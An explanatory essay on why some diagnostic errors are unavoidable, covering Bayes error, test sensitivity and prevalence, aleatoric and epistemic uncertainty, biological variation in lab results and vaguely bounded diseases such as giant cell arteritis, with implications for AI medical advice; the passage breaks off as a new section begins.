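# The limits of diagnostic accuracy and what they mean for AI medical advice

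## What does it mean to say that a diagnostic error could not have been avoided?

Doctors can seldom directly observe the disease or other condition that explains a patient's symptoms. They infer it from what the patient tells them, an examination and tests, and the same findings often fit several diseases. Some wrong diagnoses result from poor reasoning, a forgotten test or a lost result. Others are errors that any diagnostician with the same information would have made, because that information pointed to a disease the patient did not have.

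Errors that no diagnostician could have avoided limit how accurate diagnosis can be. This limit applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as much as to doctors, because it depends on the information about the patient, not on who or what interprets it. It affects how good AI medical advice can become and what patients and regulators can reasonably expect of that advice. Finding the limit requires first defining what counts as an error and what it would have taken to avoid one.

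### What counts as a diagnostic error

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The report bases this definition on the outcome alone because the patient bears the risk of harm. A doctor who follows every guideline and still names the wrong disease has therefore made a diagnostic error under this definition.

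Other definitions require that something went wrong. Schiff and colleagues look for a mistake or failure in the diagnostic process. Singh looks for a missed opportunity, meaning evidence that somebody could have done something different at the time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also considers what was possible with the information that existed then. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions and concludes that none is generally accepted, which makes error rates hard to compare across studies. A definition that requires a missed opportunity excludes unavoidable errors, so nobody can use it to count them. The wider definition includes them because it treats any wrong, missed or late diagnosis as an error, whether or not anyone was at fault.

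Newman-Toker, whose model the National Academies describe, distinguishes failures in the diagnostic process from failures in the label, the name finally given to the patient's illness. If a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray but a family doctor then spots it, the process has failed but the label is right. The National Academies committee calls this a near miss. When the label is wrong although nothing in the process failed, Newman-Toker calls it an "unavoidable misdiagnosis", which corresponds to the "no-fault" category of another researcher, Graber.

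A diagnostic error was unavoidable if the best possible diagnostician, with exactly the same information, would have made the same error. This test is stricter than checking whether the doctor followed current guidelines, because a better diagnostician might have done better than the guidelines require. It also excludes information the doctor did not have, such as the autopsy report. Applying the test takes some probability theory.

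### One test and 1,000 patients

In a passage that the National Academies quote, the physician Jerome Kassirer called a diagnosis "a hypothesis about the nature of a patient's illness" and said that no number of tests makes it certain. There are thousands of diseases, and some share the same symptoms. Even findings that doctors treat as proof of a disease have exceptions. Koplik's spots, small white spots inside the mouth, indicate measles, but reports also link them to two other viruses.

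Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test, or any other sign, separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease.

Suppose 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease (a prevalence of 10%), take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100 sick patients, 90 test positive and 10 negative. Of the 900 healthy patients, 45 test positive and 855 negative. So 90 of the 135 patients with a positive result, or two in three, are sick. Of the 865 with a negative result, 10 are sick, a little over 1%.

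Bayes' theorem does this calculation in general. It gives the probability of a cause once someone has observed its effect:

P(sick, given a positive result) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

The numerator is the share of all patients who are sick and test positive, and the denominator is the share of all patients who test positive, whether or not they are sick.

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about these patients except the test result. To make as few errors as possible, the doctor should give each patient the likelier diagnosis: sick after a positive result, healthy after a negative one. This rule misses 10 sick patients and raises 45 false alarms, which makes 55 errors, or 5.5%. Without the test, the best rule would be to call everyone healthy, which would make 100 errors. The doctor cannot get below 55 by reading, remembering or computing more, because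 the 45 healthy patients with a positive result look exactly like the 90 sick ones.

The figure depends on this group of patients as well as on the test. Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)*, write a test's average error as the prevalence times the rate of missed disease, plus the share of healthy people times the rate of false alarms. The decision rule that makes the fewest errors also changes with the prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were sick, the same test would detect 9 of them and wrongly flag about 45 to 50 healthy people, so a positive result would mean a 15% chance of disease. A doctor who ignored the test and called everyone healthy would make 10 errors, the fewest possible, while one who diagnosed the disease after every positive result would make roughly 50. (Ignoring the test produces fewer errors whenever the prevalence is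 below about 5.3%.) The highest achievable accuracy is thus 94.5% in the first group and 99% in the second, although the doctor who achieves 99% never finds the disease.

Averages also don't show how the risk of error varies between patients. Patrone and colleagues use the term "local accuracy" for the probability that a person with a particular result is classified correctly. In the first group, local accuracy is 67% after a positive result and almost 99% after a negative one.

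### The Bayes error

Statisticians call the lowest average error rate that any method can reach the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the standard definition:

Bayes error = E[1 − maxₖ p(y = k | x)]

Here x stands for everything the diagnostician knows about the patient, k runs over the possible diagnoses, and E means the average over all patients. The Bayes error is the average of one minus the probability of the most likely diagnosis. In the example, that diagnosis is wrong with probability 45/135 for patients with a positive result and 10/865 for the rest, so the average is 55/1,000. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that when there are only two possible diagnoses, the quantity to average is the smaller of the two probabilities.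 One minus the Bayes error is the limit of accuracy.

The Bayes error is the minimum over every conceivable method, however much experience or computation the method takes. A larger AI model can approach this limit but cannot pass it, except by luck on a small sample. The limit is easy to find in the example because the probabilities are given. Nobody knows the probabilities for real patients, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error indirectly.

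The Bayes error is a rate, and it does not directly show which individual errors could have been avoided. A doctor who ignores the test and calls all 1,000 patients healthy makes 100 errors, 45 more than the best rule would make. Yet a reviewer going through the files would mark 90 of those errors as avoidable, because 90 of the sick patients had a positive result. The numbers differ because the best rule, which catches those 90 patients, also raises 45 false alarms that the doctor avoided. Both figures are correct, and a study that reports a share of "avoidable" errors could mean either.

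### What a second test adds

All 1,000 patients now take a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's. Among the sick, and also among the healthy, knowing the first result doesn't help predict the second. On average, the patients fall into these groups.

| Results | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease | Likelier diagnosis | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
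| Both positive | 81 | 2.25 | 97% | Sick | 2.25 |
| One positive, one negative | 18 | 85.5 | 17% | Healthy | 18 |
| Both negative | 1 | 812.25 | 0.1% | Healthy | 1 |

With the second test, the best rule makes about 21 errors instead of 55. The entire reduction comes from the 135 patients whose first result was positive, among whom errors fall from 45 to about 11. The second test changes no diagnosis for the 865 patients whose first result was negative, because even a positive second result raises their probability of disease to only 17%. The 10 errors in that group therefore remain.

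A second test doesn't reduce errors if it is positive in exactly the same patients as the first, perhaps because both measure the same substance in the blood. It doesn't divide the patients any further, so the 55 errors remain. If the second test always gives the same result as the first in half of the patients and is independent of it in the other half, about 38 errors remain.

The second test did not raise the lowest achievable error in either case, and free extra information never can, because the diagnostician can always ignore it. Formally, this follows from the convexity of the maximum, which means that when a group is split, the larger parts of the subgroups add up to at least the larger part of the whole group. For example, of the 135 patients with a positive first result, the best rule gets the larger part right, which is 90. After the second test splits these patients into two subgroups,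 the best rule gets the larger part of each right, which is 81 plus 42.75, or about 124.

The same inequality, applied in reverse, describes what happens when somebody condenses or discards information. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses it to explain why no transformation of the data can lower the Bayes error, while some raise it. In one of its examples, replacing every number with its absolute value maps one class onto the other. A clinical note that gave only how far a hormone level was from normal, and not whether it was high or low, would similarly hide the difference between an overactive and an underactive thyroid gland.

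Real tests can injure patients, though, and the National Academies warn that one ambiguous result can set off a cascade of further tests and treatments. Real diagnosticians also fall short of the theoretical best. For example, a doctor or program that has seen few patients may misjudge what an extra finding means. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a study of how to recognise scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, describes how the error of a practical classifier can rise as it uses more signs, even though the theoretical minimum cannot. It also shows that ranking signs by usefulness one at a time does not work, because the value of each depends on the signs already in use.

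### The fewest errors and the least harm

So far every error has counted equally, but a missed disease is often worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and that doctors treat everyone they call sick. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a patient has the disease with probability p, the expected harm is 10p without treatment and 1 − p with it. Treatment therefore does less harm on average when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Patients with one positive and one negative result have a 17% probability of disease, so treating them minimizes expected harm, even though most of them are healthy.

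| Rule | Missed | False alarms | Errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, treat if positive | 10 | 45 | 55 | 145 |
| Two tests, treat if both are positive | 19 | about 2 | about 21 | about 192 |
| Two tests, treat if either is positive | 1 | about 88 | about 89 | about 98 |

With both tests, changing the rule raises errors from about 21 to 89 and cuts weighted harm from about 192 to 98. In the top row, a clinic that introduced the second test and kept minimising errors would more than halve its errors but do more harm than before, because it would miss 19 sick patients instead of 10. Harm rises because the clinic's rule minimises errors rather than harm, not because the clinic has more information. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves that additional information cannot raise the smallest achievable expected loss, whatever the loss measures, and here the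 smallest achievable harm falls from 145 to 98.

The weight of ten is a value judgement, but any weight above 4.75 favours treating the patients with mixed results.

Doctors already reason this way. The National Academies note that the threshold for testing or treatment is low for aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), where delay can do more harm than unnecessary treatment. AHRQ's *Embracing Uncertainty* describes a patient with a cough, a fever, shortness of breath and an inconclusive chest X-ray. Antibiotics are probably appropriate even though pneumonia is far from certain. When the threshold is low, a false alarm need not reflect a reasoning error. Scoring the two-test rules by accuracy alone would favor the one that misses 19 sick patients over the one that misses only one.

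### Badly defined diseases and insufficient information

In the example, we assumed that some sick and healthy patients look alike. Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, gives two reasons why this can happen in any classification task. First, the classes may be badly defined. In many typefaces the letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, so a reader needs context to tell them apart. Second, the classes may be clear but the available features unrelated to the difference between them. For example, a collector can sort shells into types by their shape, but not by the time of day when somebody picked them up.

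Medicine has both problems, and they call for different remedies. If a scan fails to show whether a lump is cancer, a more informative test may help. But if a disease has a vague or conventional boundary, no test can settle where the disease begins. Psychiatric diagnoses, as the National Academies observe, rest on lists of symptoms and their duration, with few biological tests behind them. High blood pressure is defined by thresholds, which doctors have lowered over time. Patients just above and just below a threshold may hardly differ, and the only remedies are a better definition or a decision to stop treating the threshold as important.

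Ishida and colleagues write that medical images tend to have a higher Bayes error than everyday photographs, since even specialists can disagree about the correct label. We can infer little about why specialists disagree from the disagreement alone, because the image may lack the detail needed to decide, the specialists may define the disease differently, or some of them may be wrong.

Ho also lists difficulties that don't add to the Bayes error, such as complicated boundaries between classes and too few examples to learn from. One example is a set of points whose labels are fixed but follow no pattern. The Bayes error is zero because each point has one definite label, but the only way to know the labels may be to list them all. A rare disease with many unusual forms could be similar. Someone who had seen enough cases could diagnose it from the findings, but nobody has seen enough. Errors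 in diagnosing it would be avoidable by the strict test, even if avoiding them took a better diagnostician than any now working.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it remains however much anyone learns from the same kind of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with the Swahili word *kichwa*, which means either "head" or "tail", and a coin toss. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word (it means "head"). A doctor who has only the first test result and knows the test's exact properties faces aleatoric uncertainty about each patient. A doctor who does not know the test's specificity has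 epistemic uncertainty as well.

Uncertainty that seems irreducible can become reducible when a different kind of data is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes that separate completely once the learner records a second feature, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible. The second test did this for 34 of the 55 errors. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a user gives a chatbot an incomplete description, the resulting uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer at once but becomes reducible if it can ask a follow-up question.

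Kirchhof and colleagues also find that published definitions of the two terms contradict one another. Some researchers call error aleatoric if it remains even with the best model of a chosen type, so the error from fitting a straight line to curved data counts as "irreducible". In medicine, that definition would class the mistakes of a crude scoring rule as unavoidable. The Bayes error is a safer standard because it compares a diagnostician with every possible method.

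Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small mathematical construction to demonstrate a deeper gap in the two-way division. A medical version might run as follows. Half of adults with a certain rash have an infection. Either all children with the rash have the infection or none do, and nobody knows which. A hospital with records of adults only now sees a child with the rash. A million more adult records would leave its doctors exactly as unsure, while learning the outcome of one such child's case would settle the question. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, since a single fact removes it, yet no amount of the hospital's usual data reduces it.

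Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one may collect, and adds a third category for uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. Data that include very few of the right patients are not much better than data that include none. If one record in 10,000 concerns a child, and the children's results contain a little noise, at least a quarter of the removable uncertainty remains on average after 5,000 records.

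*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and starting from the decision and its possible losses. This suits the case of weighted harm, where a 17% chance of disease matters because it is above the threshold for treatment. The older terms are still convenient as long as writers state which data they assume.

### Four senses of "unavoidable"

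Whether a diagnostic error was unavoidable depends on what information we assume the diagnostician could use. Four assumptions matter in medicine. Each allows more information than the one before, so the number of errors that count as unavoidable can fall but not rise.

An error may be unavoidable with the information in hand if the best reading of what the doctor or program had at the time would have led to the same wrong diagnosis. This is true of all 55 errors in the example, where each patient has only one test result. An error can be unavoidable in this sense even if the doctor should have looked for more information.

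An error is unavoidable with acceptable tests if it would have remained even after every further question, examination or test whose likely benefit justified its risk, cost and delay. If the second test is cheap and harmless, only about 21 errors are unavoidable in this sense, and a doctor who never ordered it bears some responsibility for the errors it would have prevented. Waiting also counts as a test, since many diseases become easier to recognise with time, though the delay may do harm. Which tests are acceptable depends on the patient. The National Academies describe a 90-year-old lawyer, still in practice, with a new 1.5-centimetre nodule in one lung. A biopsy could have shown whether it was cancer, but the risk of dying from the biopsy was high enough, and cancer likely enough, that the radiation oncologists felt comfortable treating him without one.

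An error is unavoidable with present science if no existing method could have prevented it, whatever the price or risk. Some patients have signs and symptoms that medicine has not yet recognised as a specific disease, so no referral or test will give them the right diagnosis. A claim that such errors are unavoidable should include a date, because later research may make them avoidable.

The strongest claim is that an error is unavoidable in principle, meaning that no future test could prevent it. Even a coin toss is a doubtful example of such unpredictability, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate what follows. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* argues that there will always be a limit beyond which accurate prediction is impossible, but concedes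 that medical AI research lacks the tools to measure where it lies. A diagnosis, however, usually concerns something already present in the body, so a limit on predicting a disease does not by itself establish a limit on detecting it.

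## Where in the body does diagnostic uncertainty come from?

A disease may be present in the body but impossible to diagnose from the information a doctor has. It may not have caused symptoms yet, or its symptoms may fit many other illnesses. Test results also vary in healthy people, a biopsy removes only a small piece of an organ, and some diseases have no clear boundary. Waiting, better tests or better definitions can remove much of this uncertainty. They help less with forecasting diseases that have not started, because chance partly determines who gets them.

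### Disease without recognisable signs

Meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection, can kill a child within a day, yet it begins like many harmless illnesses. Parents' accounts and medical records of 448 children with the disease show that most had only non-specific symptoms for the first four to six hours but were close to death by 24 hours. The signs that doctors learn to look for, such as a rash of small bleeds under the skin, a stiff neck and reduced consciousness, appeared after a median of 13 to 22 hours.

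This uncertainty goes away with time, but the child may die first. Some of the delay was avoidable. In 72% of the children, early signs of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), such as cold hands and feet, leg pain or an abnormal skin colour, appeared at a median of eight hours, but the median time of admission to hospital was 19 hours. A doctor who sends a child home at hour twelve has often missed signs that may not have been present at hour five.

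Other diseases cause damage that nobody notices. A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show the scar afterwards. Systematic scanning finds an unrecognised heart attack in about 1 in 5 people over 70, according to *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the joint statement of four cardiology organisations (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026). Another study found unrecognised heart attacks in 3% of people without symptoms, whose average age was 50. Most unrecognised heart attacks in older people are small, but people who have them tend to fare worse later.

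The "1 in 5" figure includes errors that might have been avoided. Mills and colleagues point out that many of these patients later remember symptoms they had not thought serious, and that some saw a doctor who missed the diagnosis. A scan can also settle the question, but whether to scan everyone over 70 depends on cost and benefit. For many of these patients, the error is therefore unavoidable only given the information available at the time.

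### Shared symptoms and unusual forms

The body produces far fewer kinds of symptom than it has ways to go wrong. *Factors in Diagnostic Error*, an introduction for the public, reports that there are over 10,000 known diseases and that any one symptom may have dozens or hundreds of possible explanations. Neighbouring organs share nerve pathways, so pain from the heart can feel like pain from the gullet, and infections of all kinds cause fever because the immune system reacts to them in similar ways.

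One disease can also cause different symptoms in different people. In a registry of 3,501 patients with heart attacks, *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* found that almost 40% did not have typical chest pain, although only 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. The share without any such pain is probably higher among all heart attacks, since people without pain are less likely to get the tests that would put them in a registry.

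The 40% depends partly on who takes the history. Among patients whose electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) showed the classic pattern called ST elevation, cardiologists working by telemedicine recorded typical pain about 15 percentage points more often than emergency physicians did. Better questioning may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups worked in different periods and saw different patients. Still, some cases recorded as atypical may be typical cases that somebody described badly, and errors caused by a poor description are avoidable.

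Different conditions can also produce the same blood test result. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and doctors cannot diagnose an acute heart attack without a rise or fall in its level. But Mills and colleagues list many other causes of such a change, including inflammation of the heart, sepsis, a clot in the lungs, a stroke and strenuous exercise. Current troponin tests cannot distinguish damage caused by lack of blood from other damage. When troponin points to acute damage but the ECG shows no ST elevation, imaging reveals something other than a heart attack in about 1 in 20 patients. A doctor without imaging who diagnosed a heart attack in every such patient would be wrong about 5% of the time, and might have no way to do better.

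A better test can often remove this kind of uncertainty, because diseases with the same symptoms still differ somewhere in the body. For example, in patients with signs of a heart attack but no blocked artery, MRI can distinguish an infarction from an inflamed heart, and it finds other causes more often than infarction. Time can also help, because the diseases progress differently.

### Fluctuations in healthy people

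A test result can change even when the patient's health has not. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge how well the kidneys work, fluctuates around a set point that differs from person to person. Laboratory measurement adds further error. Researchers express both kinds of variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

The reference change value combines the two. It is the smallest difference between two results from the same person that these fluctuations alone would rarely produce:

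Reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(analytical CV² + within-person CV²)

The second square root gives the variation of a single result. The factor √2 accounts for the variation in both results being compared, and 1.96 sets a limit that contains 95% of the differences in people whose health is stable. With an analytical CV of 3% and a within-person CV of 5%, a single result varies by about 5.8% and the difference between two results by about 8.2%, so the reference change value is about 16%. A doctor who has only the two results cannot reliably tell a smaller change from noise.

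In *The EuBIVAS project*, Carobene, Marino and colleagues took blood from 91 healthy people once a week for ten weeks and measured creatinine with two chemical methods. The within-person CV was similar with both, but the analytical CV was four times as high with the older alkaline picrate method as with the enzymatic one. Applying the formula to their figures gives the thresholds below. The last row is for an imaginary method with no measurement error.

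| Method | Analytical CV | Within-person CV | Reference change value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaline picrate | 4.4% | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| Enzymatic | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| No measurement error | 0% | 4.4% | 12.2% |

Switching to the enzymatic method lowers the threshold by about five percentage points. Perfecting that method would lower it by less than half a point more, because nearly all the remaining variation comes from the body.

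The within-person figure is uncertain. *Meta Analysis for Creatinine*, an entry in the European database biologicalvariation.eu, also gives 4.4%, but it draws partly on the same study. In *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022) pooled 37 studies and estimated 5.2%, with individual estimates ranging from 1.2% to 13.4%.

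Ordinary laboratories are also less precise than research ones. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) calculated a reference change value of 14% to 16% for creatinine, using 22 months of quality-control data from 29 Malaysian primary care laboratories. At low concentrations, the least precise tenth of the analysers had an analytical CV of more than 6%, which by the same formula gives a reference change value of 21% or higher. For triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, the reference change value was 55%, almost entirely because a healthy person's level varies so much.

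Averaging several samples reduces the effect of the body's own fluctuations, which a better assay cannot do. If the fluctuations are independent from one sample to the next, averaging four samples on each occasion halves the reference change value, from 12.6% to 6.3% with the enzymatic method. This takes more blood tests and more time, and it fails if the patient's kidneys are deteriorating quickly enough to change between samples.

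The 95% in the reference change value is the share of stable patients whose results stay within the limits. It is not, as Thöni and colleagues write, the probability that a change within the limits is due to biological variation. That probability also depends on how many of the patients are getting worse, just as the meaning of a positive test depends on prevalence. The reference change value is in effect a test with 95% specificity, and its sensitivity can be poor. If a patient's true level changes by exactly the reference change value, the measured change will fall short of it half the time.

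Set points matter for single results as well. The "normal range" on a laboratory report covers the set points of many people, so someone whose creatinine usually lies near the bottom of the range can have a large, real rise and still get a result marked normal. Neither a doctor nor a program can detect that rise without an earlier result from the same person.

### The part of the organ that nobody examined

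Giant cell arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries that affects people over 50 and can cause sudden loss of sight. To confirm it, a surgeon removes a short length of the temporal artery, at the side of the head, and a pathologist looks for inflammation in its wall. The inflammation can be patchy, so the surgeon may remove a healthy piece even though the artery is inflamed a centimetre further along.

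Chan, Lester and colleagues (2019), in *The utility of ESR, CRP and platelets in the diagnosis of GCA*, reviewed the notes of patients referred for temporal artery biopsy. Of the 139 with a clinical diagnosis of giant cell arteritis, 81 (58%) had a positive biopsy. The negative biopsies in the other 42% cannot all be counted as sampling errors. Some of these patients may never have had the disease, since the reference standard was the clinical diagnosis, and in others it may have affected only arteries elsewhere in the body.

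How much a second biopsy helps depends on which of these explanations is right. Suppose 100 patients all have the disease and a first biopsy detects it in 60. If every patient has the same 60% chance of a positive result each time, a biopsy of the other temporal artery cuts the number missed from 40 to 16. If instead 20 of the patients have no disease anywhere in either temporal artery, the first biopsy detected 60 of the other 80, or 75%. At that rate, a second biopsy would detect 15 of the 20 missed patients whose temporal arteries are diseased. That would leave 25 patients with negative results, and further samples from the same arteries could never bring the number below 20.

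*Clinical Diagnosis of Temporal Arteritis With Seronegative and Negative Biopsy Studies* (Bayas, Carranza and Swerdloff, 2022) describes a 66-year-old man with the classic symptoms of temporal arteritis, normal blood tests and negative biopsies on both sides. His doctors treated him with steroids anyway. Ten days after leaving hospital he stopped taking them, his symptoms returned, and one of the blood tests for inflammation became abnormal. This makes the diagnosis more plausible but doesn't prove it. It is a single case, and the useful evidence came from an interruption of treatment that no doctor would have ordered as a test.

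Scans usually cover a whole organ but can miss details too small for them to resolve. Mills and colleagues note that conventional computed tomography (CT) of the coronary arteries cannot reliably detect a ruptured plaque or a clot, either of which may trigger a heart attack. Newer scanners may be able to detect signs of a rupture. The remedy for problems of both sampling and resolution is a test that covers more tissue or shows it in more detail. In giant cell arteritis, for example, ultrasound can examine a longer stretch of artery than a surgeon would want to remove.

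### Diseases without a sharp boundary

Doctors who suspect giant cell arteritis usually order two blood tests for inflammation. The erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) measures how fast red blood cells settle in a tube, and the C-reactive protein (CRP) test measures a protein that the liver releases during inflammation. Neither test is specific to inflammation in the arteries.

*Utility of erythrocyte sedimentation rate and C-reactive protein* (2011) reported that 177 of 764 patients (23%) who had a temporal artery biopsy tested positive for giant cell arteritis. Of these 177, 86.9% had high CRP and 84.1% had high ESR, while seven (4%) had normal levels of both. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis*, reports that 4% to 20% of biopsy-proven cases have normal markers, depending on the study. These patients may have early disease or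 disease outside the head, or may already be taking drugs that suppress inflammation.

High values are even less decisive. *Utility of biomarkers and temporal artery biopsy length* (Atlas, Colley and Chia, 2022) found that CRP was on average 44.5 mg/L higher in patients with a positive biopsy than in those with a negative one. But the two groups overlap so much that the specificity of CRP was only 30.5% in one large cohort, according to *Biomarkers in the era of targeted therapy in giant cell arteritis*. If that figure held for the 764 patients, a high CRP would raise the probability of a positive biopsy from 23% to about 27%, and a normal one would lower it to about 11%. Doctors order biopsies partly because these markers are high, so the test would probably look better in a wider group of patients with headaches.

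The problem so far is a weak test, which is different from a vaguely defined disease. A patient whose artery is plainly inflamed under the microscope has giant cell arteritis whatever their CRP level. The disease's boundary becomes a problem when no biopsy or scan settles the diagnosis and doctors have to rely on a combination of findings. According to the review *Giant cell arteritis*, the disease has no diagnostic criteria, and doctors often misuse criteria that researchers wrote for selecting study participants.

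The current research criteria for giant cell arteritis come from *2022 American College of Rheumatology/EULAR Classification Criteria for Giant Cell Arteritis* (Ponte, Grayson and colleagues, 2022). A patient over 50 gets five points for a positive biopsy or a typical ultrasound finding, three for an ESR of at least 50 mm per hour or a CRP of at least 10 mg/L, three for sudden loss of sight, and two each for several other findings. Patients with six or more points are classified as having the disease. In a separate group of patients, the criteria had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 94.8%.

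A 70-year-old with a new headache at the temple and a tender scalp has four points. If her ESR is below 50, a CRP of 9 mg/L leaves her short of the criteria, while a CRP of 10 gives her seven points, enough to meet them. Her arteries could be the same in both cases, and CRP, like creatinine, fluctuates in healthy people.

Alli, Hossain and colleagues use a similar example in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine*. They observe that a CRP slightly above the threshold (which they print as 10 mg/dL, ten times the published value) may reflect old age, obesity or smoking, and they call the resulting uncertainty irreducible. That claim is too strong, because although the uncertainty is irreducible for someone who knows only the CRP, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy might reduce it. Their claim is better supported by the case of an 85-year-old woman who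 has a headache, an abnormal temporal artery and normal blood tests. One doctor might treat her and another might consider the disease unlikely, partly because they don't share a definition of it.

Boundaries between diseases can be vague too. Takayasu arteritis, like giant cell arteritis, inflames large arteries, but it typically begins at a younger age. *Performance of the modified 2022 ACR/EULAR giant cell arteritis classification criteria* applied the giant cell arteritis criteria, without the age requirement, to 129 patients with a clinical diagnosis of Takayasu arteritis. Five met the criteria, and all five were among the 30 whose disease had begun late. Doctors may have misdiagnosed these five, or the two categories may overlap at that age, in which case specialists have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

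Cardiologists have just changed which patients count as having had a heart attack. Under the 2018 definition, a patient whose heart was short of oxygen because of another acute illness, such as a very fast heart rhythm, could receive the diagnosis from troponin and symptoms alone. Under the 2026 definition, imaging should confirm, where feasible, either a severely narrowed artery or new damage to the heart muscle. Mills and colleagues expect that most such patients will have neither. The same patient could therefore have had a heart attack under the old definition but not the new one, and a study of a doctor or an AI system would get different error rates depending on which definition it used.

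The old definition also required a troponin level more than ten times the upper limit of normal for a heart attack caused by bypass surgery. In a large international study, 97.5% of patients who had heart surgery exceeded that level, and only levels more than 218 times the upper limit of normal were linked to a higher risk of dying. The new definition relies instead on evidence of a complication and of damage to the heart muscle, partly so that the diagnosis affects treatment. A better definition like this removes disputes about borderline patients by drawing a more useful line, but it gives the doctor no new information about them.

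New tests can also move diagnostic boundaries. Doctors used to diagnose unstable angina in patients who had heart pain at rest but no detectable muscle damage. When researchers measured troponin in stored blood samples, they found that a significant proportion of these patients had had heart attacks that the older tests were not sensitive enough to detect.

### Chance and the forecasting of disease

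When a cell divides, it sometimes makes errors in copying its DNA. These somatic mutations pass to the cell's descendants but not to the person's children. Smoking makes harmful mutations more frequent but does not determine which cell or gene they will affect. Of two people who have smoked equally, one may get a tumour and the other not, because several mutations happened to accumulate in the wrong genes of one cell line. Even identical twins can differ in this way, so researchers use twins to estimate how accurate forecasts of disease could become.

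About 14% of smokers develop lung cancer by the age of 80, according to population studies cited by Alli and colleagues. A doctor who knows only that patients smoke makes the fewest errors by predicting "no lung cancer" for all of them, and will be wrong for about 14 in 100. Information on genes, exposure and other illnesses can reduce these errors by dividing smokers into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. But data collected today cannot include a mutation that happens ten years from now.

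*Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* lists random mutation among the processes that may be irreducibly random, and argues that errors from different sources compound as forecasts extend further ahead. It compares medicine with meteorology, where the best models cannot reliably predict severe weather more than two weeks ahead, and sensors with ten times the resolution would extend that limit by only three to five days.

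Some of what looks like chance may come from incomplete measurement. Nataraj and Hemmati (2025), in *Harnessing Nonlinear Mechanics to Transform Medical Diagnostics*, describe the body as a system in which tiny differences can grow into large ones, even when fixed laws govern every step. They see this as a reason for optimism, because such a system may show warning signs before it changes abruptly. Before an irregular heart rhythm or a seizure, the body may recover more slowly from small disturbances, and a model fitted to the patient might detect the slowing. Whether perfect measurement would leave any randomness is a philosophical question, but no method now known would remove the uncertainty from a forecast decades ahead.

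Randomness in mutations limits diagnosis less than it limits prediction, because once a tumour exists, the mutations that started it have already happened. Chance still has an indirect effect through the tumour's location. A tumour beside an airway may cause a cough early, while one at the edge of the lung may cause no symptoms for years, but a sufficiently good scan could detect either. Some questions at diagnosis are forecasts, such as whether a small tumour will spread. Genetic profiling of the tumour's different cell populations can improve the answer, but it cannot reveal mutations that have yet to occur.

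Doctors can sometimes replace a long-term forecast with repeated diagnosis. For example, nobody can tell a 55-year-old smoker whether she will have lung cancer at 80, but doctors can scan her every year, and each scan only has to detect a tumour that is already there.

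## Is some diagnostic error unavoidable in principle, or only with present knowledge?

Better tests, clearer definitions and waiting can each remove some diagnostic uncertainty. If they could eventually remove all of it, every error that is unavoidable now would become avoidable. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued that medicine will never reach that point. Most of their arguments show only that doctors will always make some errors, or that a particular set of data leaves some cases undecided. It is much harder to show that no future test could settle a patient's diagnosis.

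### General laws and individual patients

In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre argued that medical error has three possible causes. People often assume only two, which the paper calls ignorance (medical science does not yet know enough) and ineptitude (the doctor was careless or unskilled). If these were the only causes, a careful doctor who knew all of medical science would never be wrong.

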